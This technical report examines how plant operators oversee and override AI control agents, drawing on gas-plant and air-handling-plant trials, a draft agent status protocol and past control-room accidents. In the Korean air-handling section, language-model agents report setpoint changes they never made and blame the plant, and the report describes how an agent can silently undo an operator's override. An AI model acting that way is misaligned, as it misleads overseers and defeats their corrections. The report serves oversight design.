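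$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

For the first test, the bound is 3/840 takeovers per hour, or about one every 12 days, so the 35 days alone could not rule out a rate of about 30 takeovers a year. If four full years, or about 35,000 hours, passed without a takeover, the bound would be roughly one every 16 months. To show with the same confidence that takeovers happen less than once in ten years, the plant would need 30 years without one.

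These bounds assume constant conditions. The first test covered five weeks of one winter, so it gives little evidence of how the agent would handle a summer storm. Hours run by an earlier version of the agent count towards a later version's record only if the two behave alike. Hours when the column was shut down do not count. If maintenance took a month each year, the four-year bound would loosen to about one takeover per 10,700 hours.

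The bounds also assume that every takeover was reported. A single unreported takeover in the four years would raise the upper bound to about one per 7,400 hours. Even a complete count would leave out cases where an operator should have taken over but did not notice the problem, or asked by phone and decided not to.

A record with no takeovers provides no evidence about how likely a takeover is to succeed, but drills could provide some. If operators took over successfully in all of 30 drills, and the drills resembled real faults, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of failure would be about 10 percent. The maintenance shutdowns presumably gave operators some practice in switching the agent off, but they had time to prepare and the column was behaving normally.

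People could probably run the column after stopping the agent, since they ran it before 2022, but they would probably use more steam. They might also find the valves in positions that no operator would have chosen, because the agent can move both valves together, which the staff say a person cannot do. The level should still be near its target, since the agent works within a band of 5 percent on either side.

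The plant relies on its operators to take over when the agent is not in control, but they may not always have the skill to do so. When ENEOS Materials adopted the agent, Masataka Masutani, who headed production technology there, described the retirement of experienced staff as a severe challenge for the industry. The operators who remain no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes and may lose the ability to do it well.

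### Several agents on one gas plant

The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same algorithm on a larger scale. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated agents were controlling the plant's acid gas removal unit, where a liquid called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the amine to drive off these gases so that the plant can reuse the liquid. Yokogawa and the plant's owner, the oil company Aramco, introduced the agents in three phases, adding sections of the unit until the agents controlled its core process.

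As at Yokkaichi, engineers trained and tested the agents on a simulator first. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that they exposed the agents to a wide range of disturbances there and left the plant's safety functions and interlocks intact when they connected the agents to the control system. Neither Engineer Live nor Yokogawa mentions a period in which operators entered the agents' proposals by hand.

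Yokogawa initially reported that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and power use by about 5 percent, but a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. It also reported a "significant decrease" in manual intervention by operators. Operators evidently still intervene sometimes, so it matters what happens when they stop only one of the agents. Neither Yokogawa's announcement nor Engineer Live's account covers this or gives the number of agents.

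Suppose one agent sets the flow of amine and another sets the steam that heats it. An operator distrusts the first agent and stops it, and the fallback controller raises the amine flow to its usual, more cautious level. The second agent learned to set the steam while the first was using less amine. If its training never included the larger flow, it may supply too little steam, and the amine will return to the gas still carrying some of the impurities it was supposed to remove. The unit would then perform worse after the override, even though the fallback controller is sound.

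A phased rollout tests only some of these combinations. If three sections each had one agent and the engineers added them in the order A, B, C, the unit would have run with A alone, then with A and B, and finally with all three. Stopping C would return the unit to running with A and B, but stopping A would leave B and C running together, a combination the engineers never tried. Three agents have eight on/off combinations, few enough to test on a simulator, but ten agents would have 1,024.

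The dashboard could offer only the combinations that engineers have tested, or a single command that stops every agent. The single command is simpler, but it returns the whole unit to conventional control at once, so the operators have to watch every section during the change.

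## A Korean air-handling plant: deciding between human and agent commands

A plant where an operator and an agent can change the same setpoints needs a rule for whose command takes priority, because the agent can overwrite the operator's correction in its next cycle. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested agents built on large language models on a working air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The software there refuses the agent's commands if a person has recently changed something. No person made a change during the live tests, so the rule has not yet been tested in a real conflict between a person and the agent.

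### The plant and its agents

The plant keeps a test chamber extremely dry, as battery factories must for some production steps. Such air conditioning takes about 43 percent of the energy used to make battery cells, according to *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026). Fresh air mixes with air returning from the chamber and passes through a rotating wheel that absorbs water vapour. The air leaves the wheel so dry that frost would form only if it were cooled to about −40 °C, its frost point. About two-thirds of the dried air then passes a chilled-water coil, electric heaters and a humidifier on its way to the chamber. The plant heats the other third to about 130 °C and blows it back through part of the wheel to dry that part.

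A programmable logic controller, a type of industrial computer, runs the equipment, and the agent only writes setpoints to the controller. Operators can change setpoints through the plant's supervisory software or through a web page on a server beside the plant. The same server hosts the agent and records all measurements about every 15 seconds.

Before the live tests, Joo and Kim gave four open-weight models, which a plant can run on its own computers, nine tasks replayed from the plant's records. In each task, a model could easily make a particular misjudgement. Giving the models a text of about 45,000 characters on the plant's sensors, equipment and past incidents raised the share of trials in which they avoided the misjudgement from about 60 percent to about 80 percent. For the live tests, Joo and Kim used the largest of the four, GLM-5.2, and the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol.

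### Fourteen live runs

In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint. It was given its goal but had to learn from refused commands which setpoint it could change and how far it could change it. In eight runs, the goal was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C using the humidity setpoint. In the other six, the agent had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C using the supply-air setpoint.

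All eight humidity runs reached the target band, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs reached theirs in 57 to 65 minutes. The two that failed started on weekdays, after other researchers' experiments had left the chamber warmer than its normal settling temperature. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours. The other ended after 41 minutes, too soon to tell whether it could have reached the target. One temperature run ended because the agent kept requesting changes after using up its allowance, but Joo and Kim do not say whether that was the 41-minute run.

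Success in 12 of 14 runs is only modest evidence of skill, because one humidity run succeeded after a single change from 5 to 6 percent, and Joo and Kim do not report any operator or conventional controller attempting the same tasks.

### One path for every command

The agent's commands can reach the plant only through a separate program that Joo and Kim call the safety layer. It checks, in order, whether the setpoint is on the list for that run, whether the value is within the permitted range, and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. It then checks the command against the plant's limits on all automated changes: absolute limits, the size of one step, the total change per hour and overall, and a waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the layer writes the value and reads it back from the controller. It logs both passed and refused commands.

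The agents sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the agents were not allowed to change in that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Some of the refused commands were reasonable. Eleven of the 15 for disallowed setpoints were for the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's notes, should be adjusted together with the supply-air setpoint.

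### How an agent can undo an override

Limits like these are only one kind of action check, and they don't detect when a permitted value contradicts an operator's command. Suppose an agent warming the chamber has set the supply air to 19 °C. At 14:00 an operator lowers the setpoint to 17 °C because a researcher has put a heat-sensitive sample there. At 14:01 the agent sets it back to 19 °C because 17 °C is too low for its goal.

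The agent has permission to change this setpoint, and 19 °C is within the range of 15 to 21 °C that Joo and Kim allowed. If the plant permits steps of 2 °C and enough time has passed since the agent's own last change, the command passes every check except the third. The waiting time would delay the command only if a person's change also restarted the timer. The agent isn't malfunctioning, since it can't tell from the number 17 that a person chose it or why.

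The operator could easily miss the reversal. Each degree of change in the supply-air setpoint eventually moves the chamber temperature by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, but the first 63 percent of that change takes about three hours. The operator's two-degree change would eventually cool the chamber by at most 0.4 °C, and by only about 0.002 °C in the first minute, so a graph of the chamber temperature would look the same whether or not the agent had restored its own setpoint.

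The third check creates a hold period, during which the layer refuses the agent's commands. Joo and Kim do not give its length, so suppose that it is 60 minutes. The layer refuses the agent's command at 14:01 and any others until 15:00. With a hold of length *H* and a time constant *τ*, the share of the operator's change that takes effect before the hold ends is

$$1-e^{-H/\tau}=1-e^{-60/180}\approx 0.28$$

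The chamber has therefore cooled by about 0.11 °C by the time the hold expires. At 15:01 the agent writes 19 again, the layer accepts it, and the chamber starts to warm. If the operator went home at 14:30, the sample is now at risk without anyone knowing.

A longer hold helps only up to a point. This change would take about nine hours to reach 95 percent of its effect, whereas the dew point responded to new setpoints within about 20 minutes, so one hold length does not suit both. The plant's speed also does not determine how long the sample will stay in the chamber. The operator needs a warning before the hold ends, say at 14:50, and the option to extend it. If nobody answers, extending the hold automatically is safer, because the operator may have left.

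The hold also has to cover more than the setpoint the operator changed. If it applied only to the supply-air setpoint, the agent could raise the chilled-water setpoint until the coil could no longer cool the air to 17 °C. The screen would still show the operator's setpoint while the air got warmer. Joo and Kim describe the check as covering any recent write to the plant, which prevents this but also means that a small manual correction stops the agent everywhere.

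At the end of each run, the test program restored the original setpoint. This removes a bad value left by an agent, but after an override it could also erase the operator's value. Joo and Kim don't say whether the third check applies to this step.

### Holding until a person releases the value

Many building controls can already make an override last. BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, ranks commands on 16 levels, with 1 the highest. According to a ruling on the standard by ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society that publishes it, each value that supports ranking has a table with a slot for every level, and the equipment uses the value in the highest filled slot. A command stays in its slot until someone clears it. Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?*, a vendor's guide, gives level 8 as the usual one for a manual operator.

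Suppose the operator writes 17 °C at level 8 and the agent writes 19 °C at level 12. The setpoint stays at 17 °C until the operator clears level 8, even if that takes a month and the agent keeps writing 19 °C. It then changes to 19 °C at once.

If the agent stops but its last command stays in the table, that command takes effect when the operator clears level 8, even two days later. Stopping an agent should therefore also clear its slot. If every slot is empty, the equipment uses a preset default, according to the OPC Foundation's *3.2.1 Command Prioritization*. An agent can also override an operator by accident, because BACnet assigns level 16 to a command sent without a level. A command from a person whose tool omits the level would therefore rank below one from an agent at level 12.

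Some values do not support ranking. For those, the most recent write takes effect, as Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains, so the agent could restore 19 °C after a minute, as before. For some types of value, the manufacturer decides whether to support ranking, so engineers have to check that each setpoint supports it before relying on it.

VOLTTRON, a software platform for building control, offers both kinds of hold. Its *Global Override Specification* lets a user lock one device or a whole building against new commands, either for a set time or, by default, indefinitely. Users can list the active locks, and the platform saves their end times so that a restart doesn't cancel them. Locking a device also resets its setpoints to their defaults unless the user turns that option off, so an operator who had just chosen 17 °C would lose that value. The specification includes no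 warning when a timed lock ends.

A hold until release is better when the operator has a reason that the agent has no data on, such as the sample. If someone forgets to release it, the plant usually loses some efficiency, whereas a timed hold that expires unnoticed brings back the condition the operator wanted to end. A forgotten setpoint can still become harmful if conditions change, so the dashboard should list every hold with its age, and operators should review the list at each shift change. A timed hold is better for small corrections that the agent may safely revise later.

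### Changes from outside the agent's server

A hold can start only if the safety layer detects that a person has changed something. One incident at the Korean plant was a series of setpoint changes made from outside the agent's server. If the layer relied only on the server's record of commands, it would miss such changes and the agent could reverse them immediately. Joo and Kim do not explain how their layer detects commands from the supervisory software.

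One method is to compare the current setpoint with the last value the layer wrote. If the layer wrote 19 °C and now reads 17 °C, something else has changed the value, and the hold should begin. The layer has to compare them just before each write, because the server's record could be 15 seconds out of date. The comparison cannot show whether a person or another program made the change, so it is more cautious to treat every unexplained change as an override. The comparison also misses an operator who enters 19 again to confirm the existing value.

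Agents would not reliably work this out themselves. Joo and Kim asked the four open-weight models to diagnose the incident from the plant's records, and the models earned only about half the points, even when their prompts included the lesson from the incident.

### What a read-back can confirm

The layer reads the setpoint back to confirm that the controller holds the value it was sent, because a reply that the write succeeded is not enough. Under BACnet, the agent's 19 °C at level 12 can enter the table successfully while the setpoint stays at 17 °C. ASHRAE's ruling describes another case, in which someone tries to release a value that does not support ranking and the equipment ignores the request but reports success. The operator would believe that the override was over, although the value had not changed.

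A read-back does not confirm that the equipment is working properly. The Korean plant's operators learned from one incident that a status flag can read normal while the drying unit runs an abnormal cycle. To catch this, a person or program has to compare the flag with physical measurements, such as the dew point at the wheel's outlet or the power drawn by its heater.

The same unit oscillated abnormally on another occasion, and the remedy was to switch it from automatic to manual mode. Stopping an agent that only writes setpoints would leave the unit in automatic mode, so operators need a separate override for the equipment's own logic.

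### What the log has to record

An agent's account of its commands cannot replace the log. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. During one temperature run, GLM-5.2 sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, with read-back values for four of them. Twice it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant. An operator who believed these messages might have looked for a fault in the controller.

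Depending on the run, 24 to 68 percent of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in what it had just read or done, compared with 4 to 19 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that scored the claims, but the other gave closely matching results from run to run. In two runs, Joo and Kim put current readings in every prompt and asked again when GLM-5.2 answered without using a tool. In those runs, 31 to 38 percent of its claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 percent in comparable but longer runs.

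For the example with the heat-sensitive sample, a useful log would contain these entries:

| Time | Who commanded | Requested setpoint | Decision | Setpoint read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Operator, through the supervisory software | 17 °C | Accepted; hold begins | 17 °C |
| 14:01 | Agent | 19 °C | Refused; hold until 15:00 | 17 °C |
| 15:00 | None | None | Hold expires | 17 °C |
| 15:01 | Agent | 19 °C | Accepted | 19 °C |

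The operator's name or role has to come from a login, not from the computer that sent the command. At the Korean plant, one server carries both the agent's commands and those people enter on the web page. If both used the same account, the log could not show whether the agent or a person had changed a value.

The log also needs the value before each change, so that an operator can restore it. The OPC Foundation's *6.4.25 AuditWriteUpdateEventType* defines such a log entry for OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial devices. The entry has fields for the old and new values, but a server that does not have the old value may leave that field empty.

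Refused commands show what the agent was trying to do, which can help engineers adjust its limits or retrain it. Recording the sensor readings behind each command helps explain mistakes. In another incident at the plant, a humidity reading that stayed at 0 percent triggered a chain of equipment stops, and a list of commands alone would not have shown the cause.

A complete log can also help rule out a command as the cause of an event. In one replayed task, the models had to find out why the drying wheel had stopped twice outside its schedule. No command had preceded the stops, which came from the unit's own automatic control. Even without the text about the plant, GLM-5.2 avoided blaming a fault in one trial because it checked the record of control actions. That reasoning works only if the record includes commands from the supervisory software as well as the server. Otherwise, a stop ordered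 by an operator could look automatic.

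## Control-room displays that misled operators, and how to show an agent's state

Operators rely mostly on the dashboard to decide whether to override an agent. If the display is wrong or leaves out information, they may stop an agent that is working properly or leave a faulty one in control. Nobody appears to have published an official investigation of an accident involving a learning agent in a plant, so the best evidence comes from three accidents in conventional control rooms.

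### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes what followed. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and pressure rose in the circuit that carries cooling water through the reactor. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

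The control room had an indicator light for this relief valve, but the light showed only the electrical signal sent to the valve. When the signal to open stopped, the operators thought the valve had closed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that they relied on the light and did not heed other indications. The plant had installed the light about a year earlier, after the relief valve stuck open, but the light could not show whether the valve had stuck open again.

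The water-level display for the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the circuit's pressure, also misled operators. The reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation, so operators judged its level from the pressurizer's. This method works only while the rest of the circuit is full of liquid. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid into the pressurizer, so its level rose even though the circuit was losing water.

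About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 3.8 cubic metres of water a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, because a full one cannot cushion changes in pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, they shut down one and cut the other to less than 0.4 cubic metres a minute. The circuit lost about 120 cubic metres of water in the first 100 minutes, an average of 1.2 a minute. On these figures, the pumps at full flow would have more than replaced the loss, but the reduced flow could not.

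The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve in the same line. By then the core had overheated, and part of it melted. The NRC reports no detectable health effects from the small radioactive releases. If the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, the accident would have remained minor. Their override worked as intended but made matters worse, because they misunderstood the plant's condition. The display was one cause. The President's Commission also faulted the emergency procedure, which did not state that the leak would continue until someone closed the backup valve.

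### Showing the result beside the command

The first requirement for a dashboard is therefore to show the measured result beside the command. After the accident, the NRC called for plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. Measuring the flow through the valve could serve the same purpose. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position*, a study for EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, tested sensors that pick up the noise of steam passing through a valve. The signal was 100 to 1,000 times stronger when the valve was open, depending on the type of valve.

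The tank from the opening section shows why one measurement may not be enough. Suppose the agent commands the tank's outlet valve to open to 60 percent, which should let out 1.2 cubic metres a minute.

| Commanded opening | Measured opening | Measured outflow (m³ a minute) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1.2 | Everything is working |
| 60% | 0% | 0 | The valve has jammed, or the command did not arrive |
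| 60% | 60% | 0 | The pipe is blocked, or the flow meter has failed |
| 60% | 0% | 1.2 | The position sensor has failed |

A dashboard that showed only the command would look the same in all four cases. The read-back at the Korean air-handling plant would tell few of them apart, because it confirms only that the controller holds the agent's value.

Adding readings can also make the important one harder to notice. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. An agent's dashboard could instead compare each command with its result automatically and raise an alarm only when they disagree. It has to allow time for the equipment to respond. If the tank's valve takes 20 seconds to open fully from shut, a change of 30 percentage points takes six seconds, so the dashboard might wait ten seconds before comparing.

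Some quantities are not measured directly, such as the amount of water in the reactor vessel. Agents often work with estimates of them, and the dashboard should label these as estimates and state the assumption behind each one. With a label such as "Vessel full, assuming no steam in the circuit", the operators would at least have known what to check.

The accident is also a reason to keep the override of an agent separate from any override of the protection system. Stopping an agent that writes the tank's setpoint by mistake makes the plant somewhat less efficient, but disabling the level switch at 2.8 metres removes the last barrier before an overflow. The dashboard's stop command should have no connection to that switch.

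### August 2003: alarms that stopped without notice

On August 14, 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in eight US states and Canada without electricity (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*). It began in the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. One of the company's operators was worried about low voltages as early as 13:13 and asked power plants to help raise them, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*.

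About an hour later, at roughly 14:14, the alarm and logging function in the control-room software failed. According to the news site btw.media, which drew on the official chronology, the first major power line was lost to a tree at 15:05:41. By then, when the operators first needed the alarms, they had been out for about 51 minutes. The software had not warned the operators that it had failed. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew of trouble with the servers but did not tell the operators that the alarms had stopped. More lines failed over the next hour, until the loss of one between the Sammis and Star substations set off the cascade.

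*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the body that set the industry's reliability standards, attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, including poor control of trees near power lines. It explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. The network was also still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05. But the alarm failure left operators less time to act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Operators who know that their alarms have failed can read the measurements directly and call neighbouring utilities, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know and so had no reason to do either.

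### Making silence visible

An empty alarm list looks the same whether the plant is calm or the alarm software has stopped. In a busy control room, the silence itself can be a clue. If alarms arrive independently at an average of one every five minutes, the probability of none in 51 minutes is

$$e^{-51/5}\approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 27,000. With an average of one alarm an hour, the probability is 43 percent, and silence means almost nothing. A good agent on a steady process will probably produce few alarms, so its operators cannot rely on noticing that something is missing.

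The second requirement is to report a missing signal as a fault. A heartbeat signal from the agent shows only that the agent is running. The alarm software needs its own test, such as an artificial alarm sent every ten minutes through the same programs as a real one to the operator's screen. If it does not arrive, a timer on separate equipment sounds a buzzer in the control room. The warning has to go to the people running the process, since a message to the computer department did not help in 2003.

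Measurements can also stop updating. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes a second failure that day, at the organisation that coordinated the grid across the Midwest. An analyst there worked on a tool that updated its data every five minutes, did not restore it properly, and went to lunch believing it was running again.

The last value then stays on the screen, and how misleading this stale value is depends on its age and on the speed of the process. If a quantity can change by at most *r* per minute, a reading that is *a* minutes old can be wrong by as much as

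$$\text{error} \le r \times a$$

When the tank's outlet is jammed shut, the level rises by 30 centimetres a minute. If the screen shows 2.0 metres and the reading is 90 seconds old, the true level could be 2.45 metres, already above the high alarm. The dashboard could instead show "2.0 m, 90 seconds ago; now possibly 2.45 m". A single age limit for all readings would be easier to set up but would suit few of them. A 90-second delay is too long for this tank but hardly matters for the chamber at the Korean plant, whose temperature took hours to respond.

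### Ukraine: restoring supply without the screens

On December 23, 2015, attackers who had broken into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors used the companies' control software to disconnect substations. Operators could no longer reverse the changes from their screens. About 225,000 customers lost power. The companies sent staff to close the substations' breakers by hand and restored supply within hours. Two months later, the US government reported in an alert that the companies were still operating under constraints.

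The companies recovered without the control-room screens or the network behind them because the breakers had local controls and staff could reach them and knew how to use them. Operators similarly need a way to stop an agent that does not depend on the dashboard or its network.

A second stop button on another web page would not meet this requirement. Suppose the dashboard and the second page are each unavailable 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are unavailable 0.01 percent of the time. If half of each page's downtime comes from outages of a shared network, both are unavailable about 0.5 percent of the time, or 50 times as often. An attack makes joint failure even more likely, because an intruder can choose to disable both.

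On the tank, engineers could run a wire from a switch in the control room straight to an input on the controller. While the switch is closed, the controller accepts the agent's setpoints. When someone opens it, the controller ignores those setpoints and uses its own equation to hold a preset level. A broken wire has the same effect as an open switch, so it cuts off the agent's control instead of leaving operators unable to stop it. The switch still depends on the controller, so if an intruder has altered the controller too, the remaining defences are the protection system and a person at the valve.

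The attack also shows that if the dashboard has authority over the agent, anyone who takes over the dashboard gains that authority. An intruder could stop a good agent, raise its limits or start one that the operators had switched off. The separate switch should therefore only be able to withdraw the agent's access, and the dashboard should not be able to restore that access.

### Five kinds of state in the Agent Status Protocol

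The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, proposed in October 2026, puts the unreachable agent at the top of its example screen. It is a first draft, version 0.1, and no standards body has reviewed or endorsed it. It is intended for software agents that converse, delegate tasks and call online tools, and none of its example applications is a process plant. It reports no trials and names testing by independent users as a future step. Even so, it is unusually specific about what to display when an agent's own report may be false, a problem that plant dashboards share.

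Each agent sends short messages to a status server, which works out the agent's current state and sends every change to dashboards and other programs. The state has five separate parts, which the draft calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of states | Possible meaning on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Idle, busy, paused, unreachable | Whether the agent's program is running |
| Health | Healthy, degraded, dependency down, stalled | Level readings have stopped reaching the agent |
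| Task | Working, awaiting approval, failed | A proposed setpoint is waiting for the operator |
| Floor | Requesting the floor, has the floor | No direct equivalent; it records whose turn it is to speak in a conversation |
| Governance | Normal, under review, quarantined | An operator has suspended the agent after odd commands |

Showing these separately reveals combinations that a single green or red light would hide. For example, the tank's agent could be busy and working on a task while its health is "dependency down". Its program would still be running, but it would base its next setpoint on old data.

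The list doesn't include the state a plant operator needs most, which is whether the agent, the fallback controller or a person is now controlling the valve. The draft allows extra fields and custom states, so a plant could add it. The control system should supply the value, because an agent may not detect that it has lost control.

### Unreachable, stalled and stale

The status server detects a lost agent by its missing heartbeats. When an agent registers, it declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. If the server receives no heartbeat for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent unreachable, a label the agent is not allowed to give itself. In the draft's example, an agent with a 10-second interval last reports at 17:01:39, and the server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04. At the longest permitted interval, detection would take 12.5 minutes, but the tank can overflow in 200 seconds.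 A plant would have to base the interval on its process safety time.

The server should keep an unreachable agent's last known task visible, marked as stale, so the operator can see what the agent was doing when it lost contact. When the agent sends any new message, the server should display the state reported in it.

The server can also send a single request to the agent's web address, if the agent has provided one. If the agent responds, its program is running and the fault is probably in its reporting. This is more worrying for a plant operator than a crash, because an agent that has stopped reporting may still be sending commands.

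An agent can freeze but still send heartbeats. To detect this, the draft adds a counter that the agent increases whenever it completes a step, such as a calculation. The agent also declares how long it may go without progress. If the counter does not change for that long while a task should be advancing, the server marks the agent as stalled. This feature is optional, as is the draft's advice to send heartbeats from the program's main loop.

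The time limit must be longer than the slowest normal step. An agent that revises the tank's setpoint every five minutes would need a limit of, say, six minutes, which is useful for finding a hung program but far too slow to prevent an overflow. Tasks waiting for human approval do not count as stalled, because waiting is normal for them, so the rule can miss a main program that hangs at that point. If a separate part keeps sending heartbeats, the dashboard could go on showing "awaiting approval" after the operator has approved.

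### When another report outranks the agent's own

A compromised agent can keep reporting that it is healthy, and an uncompromised one can also make false reports, as the language model at the Korean plant did when it reported five setpoint changes it had never made. The draft therefore accepts reports about an agent from the program that supervises it, other agents that call it, operators, and guardrails (programs that screen an agent's behaviour).

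In the governance dimension, an operator's report takes precedence over a guardrail's, and a guardrail's over the agent's. If a guardrail quarantines the tank's agent for repeatedly reversing an operator's setpoint, the operator can clear the quarantine, but the agent cannot clear it by reporting "normal". Likewise, the guardrail cannot clear a state that the operator has set. The server records who set each state.

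The rule for health is less strict. If another program finds that the agent does not respond, the server shows that finding next to the agent's own report instead of replacing it. The dashboard should then highlight the disagreement. Showing both is sensible because the fault could lie with the other program or its connection to the agent. However, the operator has to decide which report to believe, and that takes time and some knowledge of both programs.

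The draft's definition of "operator" would need changing for a plant, because it includes both people and software acting on a person's behalf, and gives them the same rank. A scheduling program could lift a guardrail's quarantine without anyone in the control room having looked at the agent. A plant could give people a separate rank, or at least have the dashboard show whether a person or a program made the decision.

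### The protocol against the three accidents

The draft would not have prevented the mistake at Three Mile Island, because it carries agents' state and deliberately leaves out their output. An agent that sends a command to a valve and marks its task as completed gives operators about as much information as the light did. A separate program could compare the command with the valve's measured position and report a mismatch as a health problem, which would then appear on the dashboard. But the plant would have to supply the sensor, the comparison and the display of both values.

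It fits the 2003 failure better, though the fit depends on which program stops. The status server detects when an agent stops sending heartbeats, but FirstEnergy lost the software that was supposed to detect problems, and the counterpart of that software here is the server itself. In the draft, the server sends no heartbeat to the dashboard, so if it stopped, the screen could go on showing its last picture of twelve agents, most of them apparently well. The example screen does list the age of each agent's last heartbeat. If the dashboard calculated those ages from its own clock, they would all start to grow together, which an attentive operator might spot. An alarm after a fixed time without any message from the server would be more dependable.

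The protocol offers little help against an attack like the one in Ukraine, because every report travels over a network and an intruder with an operator's credentials would outrank every guardrail. The protocol also does not stop agents. When an operator quarantines one, the protocol only records the decision, and other programs can respond by giving the agent no more work.

The draft's remedy for a compromised agent could mislead operators in a plant. If the operator withdraws the agent's permission to report to the status server, the server rejects the agent's messages, and after 2.5 heartbeat intervals the dashboard shows the agent as unreachable. But if the agent has a separate connection to the tank's controller, it can still write setpoints. The operator would then see the level keep changing while the agent seems to be gone. A plant should first remove the agent's permission to write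 to the control system, and the dashboard should get confirmation from the controller.

### A laboratory with a switch and an emergency stop

A chemistry laboratory in Toronto has built an interface that meets some of these requirements. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that chooses which chemical samples an instrument should analyse next. The stakes are lower than in a plant, since a bad choice mostly wastes a sample and some instrument time, but the agent operates real equipment with little supervision. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

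Before the agent can start a series of measurements, a researcher must approve the goal, method, permitted samples and maximum number of runs. A separate switch on the agent's web page lets the agent act. The software rejected one early request because the switch was still off, and the agent then posted the request for the researcher to review.

The page gets its information about current work from the instrument's own queue, not from the agent's reports. It shows which sample is running and for how long, so progress is visible even during quiet periods. It also shows when the instrument is busy with work that someone started directly in the manufacturer's software. This makes it much easier to compare commands with results than it was at Three Mile Island.

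The page has three controls for halting the agent.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-execution switch | Withdraws permission before the agent's next action that changes something | Actions the agent has already taken |
| Stop | Cancels the agent's current turn | The approved series, unless someone abandons it, and the run in progress |
| Emergency stop | Withdraws permission, refuses new runs and blocks automatic restarts until a person releases it | The run in progress |

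The last two are easy to confuse. A background program wakes the agent whenever a measurement finishes, so if a researcher presses Stop during a run and does nothing else, the agent will apparently start again when that run ends. The emergency stop prevents this. Its name could still mislead someone used to the red button that halts a machine, because the instrument continues its current run. Liu and colleagues do not say what happens to runs already waiting in the queue, which can hold 20. If each run took 15 minutes, as they assumed in simulations, a full queue would take five hours.

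The switch's scope is also unclear. Liu and colleagues say in one place that it controls the agent's autonomous operation in general, but their list of permissions links it only to registering samples and to single runs outside an approved series. A researcher who turned it off during a series would need to know which description applies.

All three controls are on the same web page, so they could become unavailable together. People can still operate the instrument through the manufacturer's software on the computer beside it. After the main series, the laboratory's software rejected a request from the agent while someone was operating the instrument this way. The manufacturer's software is somewhat like the local controls at the Ukrainian substations, though using it occupies the instrument and does not switch the agent off.

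The researcher also bypassed the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 runs, the researcher wanted every sample measured, which required 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved series, so someone wrote the new limit directly into the database. The change was harmless here, but operators at a plant whose dashboard lacks a legitimate way to change a limit will probably do the same, and then the approval on record will no longer match what the agent is allowed to do.

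Liu and colleagues never used Stop or the emergency stop while the real instrument was running. On the tank, an emergency stop built the same way would block the agent's next setpoint but leave the last one in force, even if it was 2.7 metres. A useful test would be to press the emergency stop just after the agent sends such a setpoint, with another command waiting, and then to repeat the test with the dashboard's network cable unplugged. The measured level and the controller's active setpoint would show whether the stop had worked.

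## Control-room experiments: whether operators can take over in time

A working stop command protects a plant only if an operator uses it soon enough. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic reasons to doubt that operators will. She wrote mainly about process plants, decades before any of them used learning agents.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators keep the remaining tasks, which mostly involve rare and abnormal situations. Automation also removes the routine work through which operators would have learned to handle these situations.

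Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automated process for years may control it like a beginner. The swings also make a fault harder to diagnose, because the operator can't tell whether a fault or too large a correction is causing them. Takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation.

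Operators also need to know what the process is doing. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually controlled plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation.

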